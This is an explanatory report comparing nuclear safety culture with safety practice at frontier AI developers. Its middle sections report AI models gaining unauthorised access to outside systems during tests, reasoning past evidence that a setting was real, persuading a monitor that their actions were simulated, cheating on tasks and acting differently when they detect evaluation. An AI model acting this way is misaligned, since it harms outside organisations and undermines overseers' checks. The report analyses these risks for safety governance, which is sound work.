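# How well nuclear safety culture transfers to AI developers

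## What is nuclear safety culture, and what does it rest on?

Nuclear safety culture is the set of attitudes and working arrangements that put safety first at the companies that run nuclear plants, their suppliers and their regulators. The nuclear industry took up the idea after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In the 2020s, some people began to recommend it to frontier AI developers, the companies that train and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggested that AI developers might have to produce evidence of their safety culture or score well in independent assessments of it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which cites David Manheim's 2023 paper on building such a culture for AI, included it among the things auditors could check. The recommendation reached the general press in autumn 2026. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety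 layers like nuclear plants*, David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, argued that the leading laboratories need to operate like aviation or nuclear power. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj presented the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model to follow.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them by the problem they address: the early control of a transformative technology, security rivalry between states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Comparisons between AI and the bomb are usually about deterrence or arms control. This report covers only plant safety, which concerns how an organisation in charge of a dangerous process avoids a disastrous mistake. Hatz describes the work that applies plant safety to AI as relatively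 new and quite optimistic.

Narrowing the comparison in this way weakens a standard objection that nuclear weapons are a single class of military hardware while AI has uses across the whole economy. Other differences on Hatz's list still apply: AI develops quickly, private companies dominate it, and there is no consensus about its risks. Each directly affects whether a plant operator's habits would work in an AI company.

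### From Chernobyl to a definition

The idea of nuclear safety culture is older than the term. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, an investigation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US civil nuclear plants, concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were in management rather than hardware (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014, *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*). The term came in 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reviewed the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. INSAG concluded that formal procedures were not enough and that the industry also had to create and maintain a "nuclear safety culture".

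INSAG used the phrase again in 1988 and other writers adopted it, but for some years nobody had settled what it covered or how to assess it. INSAG responded with the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), a booklet of about thirty pages known as INSAG-4. The IAEA's *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020), a working document meant to align the guidance of several nuclear bodies, still quotes INSAG-4's definition.

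INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which establishes that plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance". "Characteristics" covers structure, such as reporting lines, budgets, training and review committees, while "attitudes" covers how people think about their work. The definition applies to both organisations and individuals, so neither can make up for carelessness in the other. "Overriding priority" means that safety takes precedence over the production schedule when the two conflict.

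The last part of the definition requires proportion. A faulty emergency pump deserves more attention than a dripping tap. This assumes that an organisation already knows, at least roughly, which problems matter. Nuclear plants have safety analyses for that purpose. Some are probabilistic, meaning that they estimate how often accidents will happen by combining the frequencies of faults with the chances that safeguards fail. INSAG expected plants to consult such analyses regularly when making decisions, and to use them to teach staff which features keep a plant safe.

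### The levels of INSAG-4

INSAG began with legislation because it reasoned that requirements set at a high level shape how people act. For plant safety, the highest level is the legislative one, "at which the national basis for Safety Culture is set". Governments pass the laws and back them with regulators who have enough staff, money and powers, and who can work without undue interference. They also minimize conflicts of interest, so that bodies with less direct responsibility for safety cannot put pressure on safety decisions. The appendix to INSAG-4 turns this into questions for any government, such as whether the budgets of regulatory agencies have kept pace with inflation and the growth of the industry.

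In this scheme the regulator is strong, but the company that operates the plant keeps formal responsibility for safety. Regulators write requirements that are clear but not so detailed that they unduly constrain the operator, and they leave room for new methods alongside proven ones. INSAG wanted relations between regulators and operators to be open and cooperative, yet formal enough to reflect their different responsibilities. Citing INSAG-4 as a model for companies alone therefore leaves out its top layer.

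Company policy is the next level below the law. An operator publishes a statement that nuclear safety has the utmost priority, overriding production and project schedules if necessary, and its board regularly discusses safety. It employs enough experienced people to do safety work without undue haste. Large organisations also have independent internal units that scrutinise safety practices and report to senior management with the same prominence as the other main functions. INSAG used the term "self-regulation" for a company's regular review of its own practices, with help from competent people outside the normal chain of command. The term now more often describes an industry that sets and polices common rules for itself.

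INSAG-4 describes how managers turn the policy into daily practice, including how they reward and discipline staff. They do not reward high output at the expense of safety, and they base incentives partly on safety performance. They treat an error mainly as something others can learn from, so they encourage staff to report their own mistakes. They discipline people for repeated deficiency or gross negligence, but never in a way that would teach staff to hide errors, and INSAG conceded that this balance is delicate. INSAG also looked for small signs that managers are sincere, such as discussing a safety-related restart delay with their staff and using it to show that safety comes first.

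INSAG asked individuals for a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. Before starting a job that affects safety, a worker asks whether they understand it, what could go wrong, what the consequences would be and what to do if a fault occurs. The worker then follows the procedure, avoids shortcuts and stops to think if something unexpected happens. Afterwards they report the results, both routine and unusual. The IAEA's 2020 working document adds that people should establish that an action is safe before they proceed, rather than proceed until someone shows that it is unsafe.

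INSAG thought questioning would become largely automatic for routine tasks, but that new and unusual tasks important to safety call for slower thought and written procedures. This suits a plant where most work is routine. It would be a much greater burden on an organisation whose work is mostly new.

INSAG-4 also covers the organisations that design plants and carry out research for them, which it treats as separate from the operator. It expects researchers to watch for misuse of their work, and designers to have a formal channel for telling operators about anything that might invalidate an earlier safety analysis. Frontier AI developers largely do their own research, design and operation, so the same company would send and receive these warnings.

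INSAG warned that good practices "are not sufficient if applied mechanically", because the work also takes alertness, judgement and a sense of accountability. It expected everybody in the industry to read the list and reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added observable signs and well over a hundred questions for self-examination, which it did not want anyone to use as a yes-or-no checklist. INSAG wrote in the present tense, as though the practices were already in use, but explained that these were the circumstances it sought to promote. INSAG-4 therefore describes an ideal and is not evidence of how plants behaved in 1991.

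*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what past technological disasters can teach AI developers, repeats a warning from the sociologist Susan Silbey that engineers often treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. In the paper's view, culture performs no safety actions by itself, but it makes some actions legitimate, such as a junior operator overriding a senior one because safety demands it. The junior operator still needs a way to stop the process, and an employer or a law that will back the decision.

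### Who upholds it

The IAEA advises and reviews by publishing standards and sending Operational Safety Review Teams, made up of international experts, to plants. According to *Affirmative safety*, these teams examine areas such as leaders' commitment, training, risk reporting and safety resources, then identify possible improvements. In the United States, the industry has its own evaluator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), founded after Three Mile Island, but the NRC has the power to grant a licence or order a plant to shut down.

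The NRC has not used that power to make a good safety culture compulsory. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) sets out an expectation that everyone who works with nuclear materials under the agency's authority, from plant operators and hospitals to suppliers of safety-related components, will establish and maintain a positive safety culture. It lists nine traits of such a culture, including leaders who show their commitment to safety in their decisions, staff who can raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and a questioning attitude. But a policy statement is not a regulation, and the agency explained that it cannot enforce the statement against the companies it licenses. The commissioners kept the option of writing a rule but judged that, for the time being, a statement was a better way to engage the people concerned. They added that the traits were not meant for inspections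 and that the NRC "will not monitor or trend values".

Critics found the NRC's policy statement on safety culture weak. *NRC and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2014), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the agency was on record as thinking safety cultures "swell" while taking no steps to require them. That is a fair description of the policy statement, but the NRC also addresses safety culture through its ordinary reactor inspections, which it revised in 2006 to take fuller account of it.

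An inspector starts from a concrete failing, such as maintenance carried out without an approved work order. The inspector issues a finding and, if the failing seems to come from a wider weakness in how the plant controls its work, attaches a label that records the weakness. Morrow and colleagues describe how the labels worked at the time of their study. Each belonged to one of three "cross-cutting areas": human performance, the identification and resolution of problems, and the freedom of staff to raise concerns. In the first two areas, four or more findings with the same specific label within twelve months counted as a theme. If the NRC then doubted the scope or progress of the plant's efforts to address the theme, it recorded a "substantive cross-cutting issue". The NRC also uses inspection findings and performance indicators to place every plant in one of five columns of a table, which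 determines how closely it watches the plant and how it responds, from management meetings to an order to shut down.

The NRC enforces rules about conduct and infers the state of the culture from patterns in that conduct. This matters for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement, because the unenforceable expectation about culture rests on many enforceable requirements. For example, an inspector can cite a plant for a missing work order only because the plant was required to have one.

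The NRC is now relaxing this system. On 26 January, the commissioners approved a plan to characterise findings only by broad area instead of by specific label, and told staff to re-evaluate the threshold for a theme (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). In March they adopted a leaner system of oversight. Together with changes from 2025 and others proposed for security inspections, it cuts baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency cites better plant performance, advances in technology, and direction from Congress and the president as reasons. In January the commissioners had also asked for data to show that inspectors could still catch a decline in safety as early as possible after any reductions. Even so, broad labels give less information about which habit is failing, and shorter inspections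 give inspectors fewer chances to notice the failure.

### Does a better culture go with a safer plant?

The best evidence from US plants comes from Morrow and colleagues, two of whom worked at the NRC and one at INPO. In the summer of 2010, a survey went to about a hundred randomly chosen people at each site. Of the 6,333 people invited, 2,876 gave usable answers. They worked at 63 sites, or 97 percent of the country's operating nuclear plants. Staff rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The final version had 60 statements in nine groups, including management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and training quality. The researchers averaged the answers for each site and compared these averages with eleven performance measures for 2010 and again for 2011. The measures included unplanned reactor shutdowns, inspection findings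 labelled as cultural, safety complaints to the NRC, rates of human error and accidents at work.

Sites with higher safety culture scores tended to have fewer problems. The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the eleven measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. Chance alone would produce about one significant result out of 22, so 13 are hard to dismiss as noise. The significant correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.45, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 would mean a perfect relationship between higher scores and fewer problems. The researchers estimated that culture accounts for 7 to 21 percent of the variation in most of the measures. The results were not consistent across measures or years. Unplanned shutdowns correlated with the overall score in both years, but human error did so only in 2010 and safety complaints only in 2011. The rate of accidents at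 work had no significant correlation with the overall score in either year.

Morrow and colleagues say that a single survey and a set of correlations cannot show that culture causes performance. The survey ran in mid-2010, so staff at a plant that was having a bad year may have rated its culture lower as a result. Some of the performance measures also count findings that inspectors had attributed to cultural weaknesses, which makes part of the agreement unsurprising. Serious accidents are too rare to analyse, so the study relies on smaller events that may be early signs of trouble.

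The researchers also point out that there is no accepted threshold between a healthy and an unhealthy culture. Two years later, participants raised similar doubts at an IAEA conference marking thirty years of the concept. The executive summary of the IAEA's *Human and Organizational Aspects of Assuring Nuclear Safety* asks whether the sector has defined safety culture clearly and put it adequately into practice, and reports that the collective answer was no. Participants warned against relying too heavily on numbers, because indicators cannot fully capture trust and communication. They also reported that superficial programmes to change a culture may seem to help for a while but then have little effect on it, or even harm it.

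At nuclear plants, safety culture survey results have a modest and fairly consistent correlation with performance, though specialists still argue about the concept of safety culture. Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the correlation would appear in other industries. Testing it in another industry would require a comparable survey and comparably good performance records. US nuclear plants have those records because the NRC and INPO collect the same figures from every site, year after year. An AI developer that wanted to repeat the study would first have to decide which events to count.

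## Do AI developers know their hazards well enough for such a culture to work?

The staff of a nuclear plant know which accident they must prevent. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so if cooling fails for long enough, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. Many sequences of events lead to that outcome, but engineers have spent decades listing them. A worker can judge whether a job matters for safety by asking if it could affect the cooling or the barriers around the fuel.

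Plants also help their staff answer these questions. Written operating limits state, for example, how many pumps must be available while the reactor runs. INSAG-4, the IAEA booklet that defined safety culture, asks whether staff can list recent violations of those limits and describe how they happened. Control room crews retrain on simulators, in sessions based on real events and on difficulties the crews have had. INSAG-4 asks whether the simulator is updated as soon as the plant is modified. Staff also read reports on events at their own and other plants, and the IAEA runs an international system for sharing such reports.

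### How nuclear engineers estimate the risk

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts multiply the frequency of a fault, such as a burst pipe, by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. They then add up the results for all the accident sequences they have identified.

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose a fault happens once in 100 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The main safeguard fails 1 time in 1,000, and an independent backup fails 1 time in 100. The expected frequency of an accident is:

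1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

That is one accident in 10 million reactor-years. Now suppose that something can defeat both safeguards at once, such as a flood in the room that houses them, and that this happens in 1 fault out of 10,000. This adds a second route:

1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000

Together, the two routes lead to about 11 accidents in 10 million reactor-years, eleven times the first estimate. The shared cause is ten times rarer than a failure of the main safeguard, yet it accounts for ten of the eleven accidents. Analysts therefore need good reason to treat two safeguards as independent. They also need a list of possible faults, records of how often each occurs, test results for the safeguards, and a plant that stays similar enough for old figures to apply.

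AI developers lack most of this. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people even in the worst conditions, doesn't have the base rates, well-defined failure modes or stable behaviour that would make a numerical safety target meaningful. Navaie adds that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, a difficulty that engineers in older industries largely don't face.

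### The test incidents of 2026

Incidents at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show which of these inputs are missing in practice. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, which asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data in a fictional scenario. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The four cases covered seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

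One of INSAG-4's questions for workers is "Are there any unusual circumstances?" The models in these runs encountered unusual circumstances and mostly explained them away. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when Anthropic showed them the same evidence without the earlier context. Another model accepted that its target was real but assumed that it had permission. A third spent a long time checking, reached the wrong answer, and stopped when it realised its mistake, though in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on.

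It was up to the people who prepared the tests to ask what could go wrong. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution, and its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

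Part of this hazard was ordinary. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and nuclear plants teach habits like verifying an isolation barrier before starting work. The models' tendency to reason away the evidence was much harder to foresee. Anthropic had seen milder forms of this behaviour but had not been tracking it closely, and the company still hasn't found a single root cause.

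The most serious case also shows how a shared cause can defeat two safeguards. Mythos 5 mistakenly believed that its setting was simulated, which weakened its restraint. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors, another Claude model that reads records of what a model did, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning convinced it that the setting was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors catch these actions reliably, so the company has other layers of protection. But it would need to show how far those layers fail independently before multiplying their failure rates to estimate the chance that all of them fail.

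The frequency of the initial fault is also unknown. When Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions behind this behaviour, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in ordinary use, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use. The company also thinks the figure is probably too high, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore grades its conclusions in words, rating the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and calling unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely". Even careful judgements of this kind don't let an outsider calculate how much the risk rises when one safeguard turns out to be weaker than expected.

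### Manheim's obstacles, three years on

David Manheim argued in a 2023 paper on building a safety culture for AI that such a culture usually requires agreement about the risks, which the AI field did not have. By 2026 there was more agreement about what had happened than about what it meant. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and the company both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two disagreed about why newer models behaved better. If the reason is better training, the hazard is shrinking, but if the newer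 models recognise that they are in a test, the results may be weak evidence about the hazard.

Manheim also observed that people pay more attention to a danger when they meet it regularly or when it could hurt them personally. A reactor operator works next to the reactor, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. The 2026 incidents did happen, but the organisations whose systems Claude entered had no part in the tests, and Anthropic notified them afterwards.

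Manheim also saw the lack of routines as an obstacle. Safety cultures tend to grow around checklists and exercises that deal with current risks, and Manheim thought most AI risks didn't lend themselves to these, but suggested adversarial testing and audits as possible ways to build such routines. This obstacle has changed the most since 2023. Anthropic audits its models before release, has searched about 481 million records of model activity for similar incidents, and has turned its own incidents and one involving OpenAI's models into repeatable tests. These tests resemble nuclear plants' use of reports from other sites in training.

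However, AI models may behave differently when they detect a test, unlike a reactor's cooling pump. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this was influencing a choice. It found strong signs in 43 percent of audit records, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's documentation and objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

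The effect may be large in some settings. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, a task that offered a chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Anthropic wrote of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, that such awareness had so far had "only modest behavioral effects". Still, a developer that relies on drills has to know whether a model behaves in them as it normally does.

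The last obstacle is the habits that AI companies inherited. Manheim says some of their norms came from academia, where few researchers consider the risks of their own work, and others from startups, which want to move fast. Navaie offers limited evidence about the academic norms. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations in some substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. Even so, these researchers seem to admit uncertainty readily but rarely have anyone else check their results. Commercial pressure also encourages AI companies to move fast.

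### A machine that changes every few months

Reactors run for decades, so their staff can learn one machine well. INSAG-4 requires systematic independent examination of any plant modification that affects safety, and it says managers should scrutinise how their organisations control design changes. These checks keep the plant close to the one the safety analysis describes.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*). It then released version 5.1, and announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). In early testing, Fable 5.2's new safeguards blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than 5.1's, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust.

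Test results for one model are a poor guide to the next. In the rebuilt security test, Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions in 22 percent of runs with Claude Opus 4.7, 39 percent with Opus 4.8, 82 percent with Mythos 5 and 33 percent with Mythos 5.1. The drop after Mythos 5 is encouraging, but an estimate of Mythos 5's risk based on the older models would have been far too low.

A decision during the training of Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to control changes under these conditions. Anthropic trained one version with tasks meant to teach it proper limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It trained a second version without them, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found this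 version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake that stemmed from imperfect information, and says the removal probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Anthropic had reviewed the change, as a nuclear plant would have, but its measurements were not precise enough to show whether alignment had really declined.

### When the staff are AI agents

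INSAG-4 addresses human staff, who can grasp the consequences of a mistake and take pride in careful work. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, now do much of the work at frontier AI developers. People are still involved, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. But a safety culture that covers only human employees now misses a large part of the company's work.

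In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also do so in a team. Their study followed up *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that they may not. In one task, agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and typically repeated each set-up about 30 times.

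The teams' software usually caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, but only about one point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. A developer therefore can't forecast how a team will behave from tests of single agents, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

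In the sepsis task, teams of agents differed from single agents mainly because of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover the harm, and to fix it once they had discovered it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the difference. They explained the difference less clearly in the news task.

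Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat and reviews of each coder's work, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap either. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and then make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software. Ten further tasks, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, gave broadly similar results for the one older model with a clear gap.

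INSAG-4 recommends a similar remedy. It tells managers to define responsibilities so that there are no omissions, overlaps or "problems of shared responsibilities", and it asks whether a senior manager has nuclear safety as a prime responsibility. The experiments used only Claude models on fairly small tasks, but they suggest that the clear authority in nuclear safety culture carries over to AI staff better than a general appeal for everyone to care about safety.

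### Were nuclear hazards ever that well known?

The nuclear industry understood its hazards less well than the comparison so far suggests. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl surprised the experts too. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. At Chernobyl, the rods meant to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power as they entered the core. Specialists had noticed this flaw at another Soviet plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was.

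A questioning attitude is meant for such cases and doesn't require a complete list of hazards. In the Anthropic incidents, a person or model that stopped at the first sign of a live internet connection would have prevented most of the harm, even without a theory of misalignment.

This is a good reply, but an incomplete one. Before both accidents, nuclear experts knew that an overheated core was the main danger, but they misjudged how a core might come to overheat. AI developers are also less sure what the main danger is. A questioning attitude will help their staff notice something odd, but without a settled idea of the worst outcome, they will find it hard to judge how much attention it deserves.

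INSAG-4's guidance for research and design organisations may suit AI developers better than its guidance for operators, because it concerns people whose knowledge is still changing. One of its questions is whether researchers understand how others will use their results, including for conditions outside the range of their experiments. Anthropic faces this problem whenever it uses a simulated test to predict behaviour in the real world. In the rebuilt security test, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far the results generalise.

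INSAG-4 asks designers whether they have validated their computer models "for the specific circumstances" in which they use them, and how they report that an earlier result may be invalid. Anthropic's incident reports are an example of such reporting. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures and wrote that Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. INSAG-4 also suggests that designers bring in outside experts when they lack experience with a new technology. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to records and staff.

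An AI developer could adopt all of these practices now, because they don't depend on a complete list of hazards. INSAG-4's hardest question for researchers concerns cases where someone reports that a safety analysis may be wrong and nothing changes: "What is the appeal route if the first level of notification is ineffective?" An AI developer's staff will need that route most when their warning would delay a release.

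## Can safety come first while AI developers race one another?

Putting safety ahead of the production schedule, as INSAG-4 requires, costs money, at least in the short run, and so does having enough staff to do safety work without rushing. Nuclear operators could afford both partly because of how they earned their income, and AI developers earn theirs differently.

### Why nuclear operators could afford caution

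For decades, US nuclear plants belonged to utilities that were usually the only supplier in their area. Under cost-plus pricing, regulators set the utilities' prices to cover costs plus a return, so a utility could generally pass the cost of an extra inspection on to its customers. But Hausman (2014) suggests that this arrangement may have weakened the utilities' incentive to avoid outages.

Safety and output also often go together at a reactor, since a plant that has shut down sells no electricity. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an executive of INPO, the industry's own evaluator, estimates that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. The executive was making the case for INPO's work, but Camacho also cites 1998 MIT research that linked this work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

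Nuclear companies also share a reputation. INPO's founders assumed that one accident could ruin the whole industry, and later events partly supported this assumption. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan halted an expected nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to give up nuclear power, although operators in those countries had no part in the accident.

US operators share the bill for an accident too, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains how this works. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If the damage exceeds that sum, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay a "retrospective premium", so called because it falls due after the accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that every large reactor owes an equal share, up to about $158 million.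 The maximum is therefore:

95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion

The first $500 million and a possible 5 percent surcharge bring the total to a little over $16 billion. Congress decides whether to provide more.

The operator that caused the accident pays the same retrospective premium per reactor as everyone else. If it owned a single reactor, the other operators would pay about 99 percent of this second layer. The premium therefore does little to deter a careless operator, which has more to fear from losing its reactor. It mainly gives the other operators a financial reason to care how that operator runs its plant. Operators have not yet had to pay the premium for a major accident. Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island, well within the $140 million then available in the first layer.

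### Who has a reason to stop an early release?

An example with invented numbers shows why this shared exposure matters. Suppose that releasing a product early would earn a firm 100 but add a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the firm 5,000 and its peers a total of 15,000.

The firm's expected result: 100 − (1% × 5,000) = 50

The peers' expected loss: 1% × 15,000 = 150

The firm expects to gain 100 from the early release and lose 50 from a possible accident, so it releases. Its peers expect to lose 150, which leaves the whole group 100 worse off. A penalty of more than 50 would make the early release unprofitable for the firm, and the peers could spend up to 150 on a system for imposing such penalties without being worse off than if the release went ahead.

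This reasoning depends heavily on the assumed 1 percent chance of an accident. If the true figure is 0.1 percent, the peers expect to lose only 15 while the firm expects to gain 95, so stopping the release would do the group more harm than good. The break-even probability is 0.5 percent, where the expected cost of an accident to everyone, 0.5% × 20,000, equals the gain of 100. AI developers mostly can't estimate such figures, so two of them could honestly disagree about whether releasing the same model was reckless.

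Competition makes the release harder to stop. Suppose a rival is about to launch a similar product, and waiting would cost the firm another 80 in lost customers. Releasing early now leaves the firm 130 better off than waiting, so only a penalty above 130 would stop it. The example also leaves out harm to the public, which neither the firm nor its peers will fully count unless someone makes them pay for it.

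### Production pressure at Davis-Besse

The nuclear industry had a shared reputation, a shared bill and a powerful regulator, but production pressure still delayed a safety inspection at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In August 2001, the NRC asked the operators of certain reactors either to inspect the tubes on top of the reactor vessel for cracks by the end of the year or to justify waiting. Inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March. According to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*, the company told the NRC that stopping early could be costly and could cause power shortages in Ohio. The NRC drafted a shutdown order but then agreed to a mid-February shutdown.

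In March, workers found a pineapple-sized cavity in the six-inch steel cap of the vessel. Acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten through to a thin steel lining that was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The reactor could have run for another two to 13 months before the cap failed, according to the NRC's preliminary estimate.

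FirstEnergy's operating company, FENOC, interviewed more than 120 people to find out why staff had missed the corrosion for years. FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002) blamed a focus on production, set by management, and a habit of doing the minimum the regulator required. Senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety. Staff assumed a problem was not serious until someone proved it was, the reverse of a questioning attitude. On paper, the plant had adequate programmes for controlling corrosion, and the company concluded that following them would have prevented the serious damage.

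Oversight failed as well. GAO found that the NRC had rated the operator a good performer, which led to fewer inspections, and that inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion without recognising what they meant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency allowed the delay in large part to save FirstEnergy money. Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, rejected this in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), replying that the agency's experts had agreed unanimously that a short delay raised no significant safety concern, that the cracks matched their predictions, and that they had not known about the corrosion. The last point is fair, and it weakens the claim that the NRC knowingly put money first. But GAO's consultants found that the agency's risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level of risk the agency generally accepted.

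Caution would have cost FirstEnergy far less than the two-year shutdown and preparations for restarting, which cost about $640 million. NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* reports an additional fine of more than $5 million, the largest the agency had ever imposed, and a $28 million settlement with the Justice Department. In the settlement, the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC, according to NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). So a company may have strong financial reasons to be safe and still fail, if its managers are judged on this year's output and the company doesn't pay for neglect until several years later.

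### What happened when nuclear plants had to compete

The focus on production at Davis-Besse began in the mid-1990s, before most US electricity markets opened to competition. Around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which sold power at market prices and could not rely on regulators to cover their costs. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

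Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* tested this fear by comparing how safety changed at the reactors that were sold with how it changed over the same years at those that stayed under price regulation. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of industry-wide safety improvements. Hausman also controlled for differences between plants, such as size and technology.

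Safety did not get worse, and it may have improved. Reactors under new owners had fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the results held up when Hausman changed the details of the analysis. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram separately found that output rose by 10 percentage points after the sales. The safety results are more striking given that more running time could have meant more incidents.

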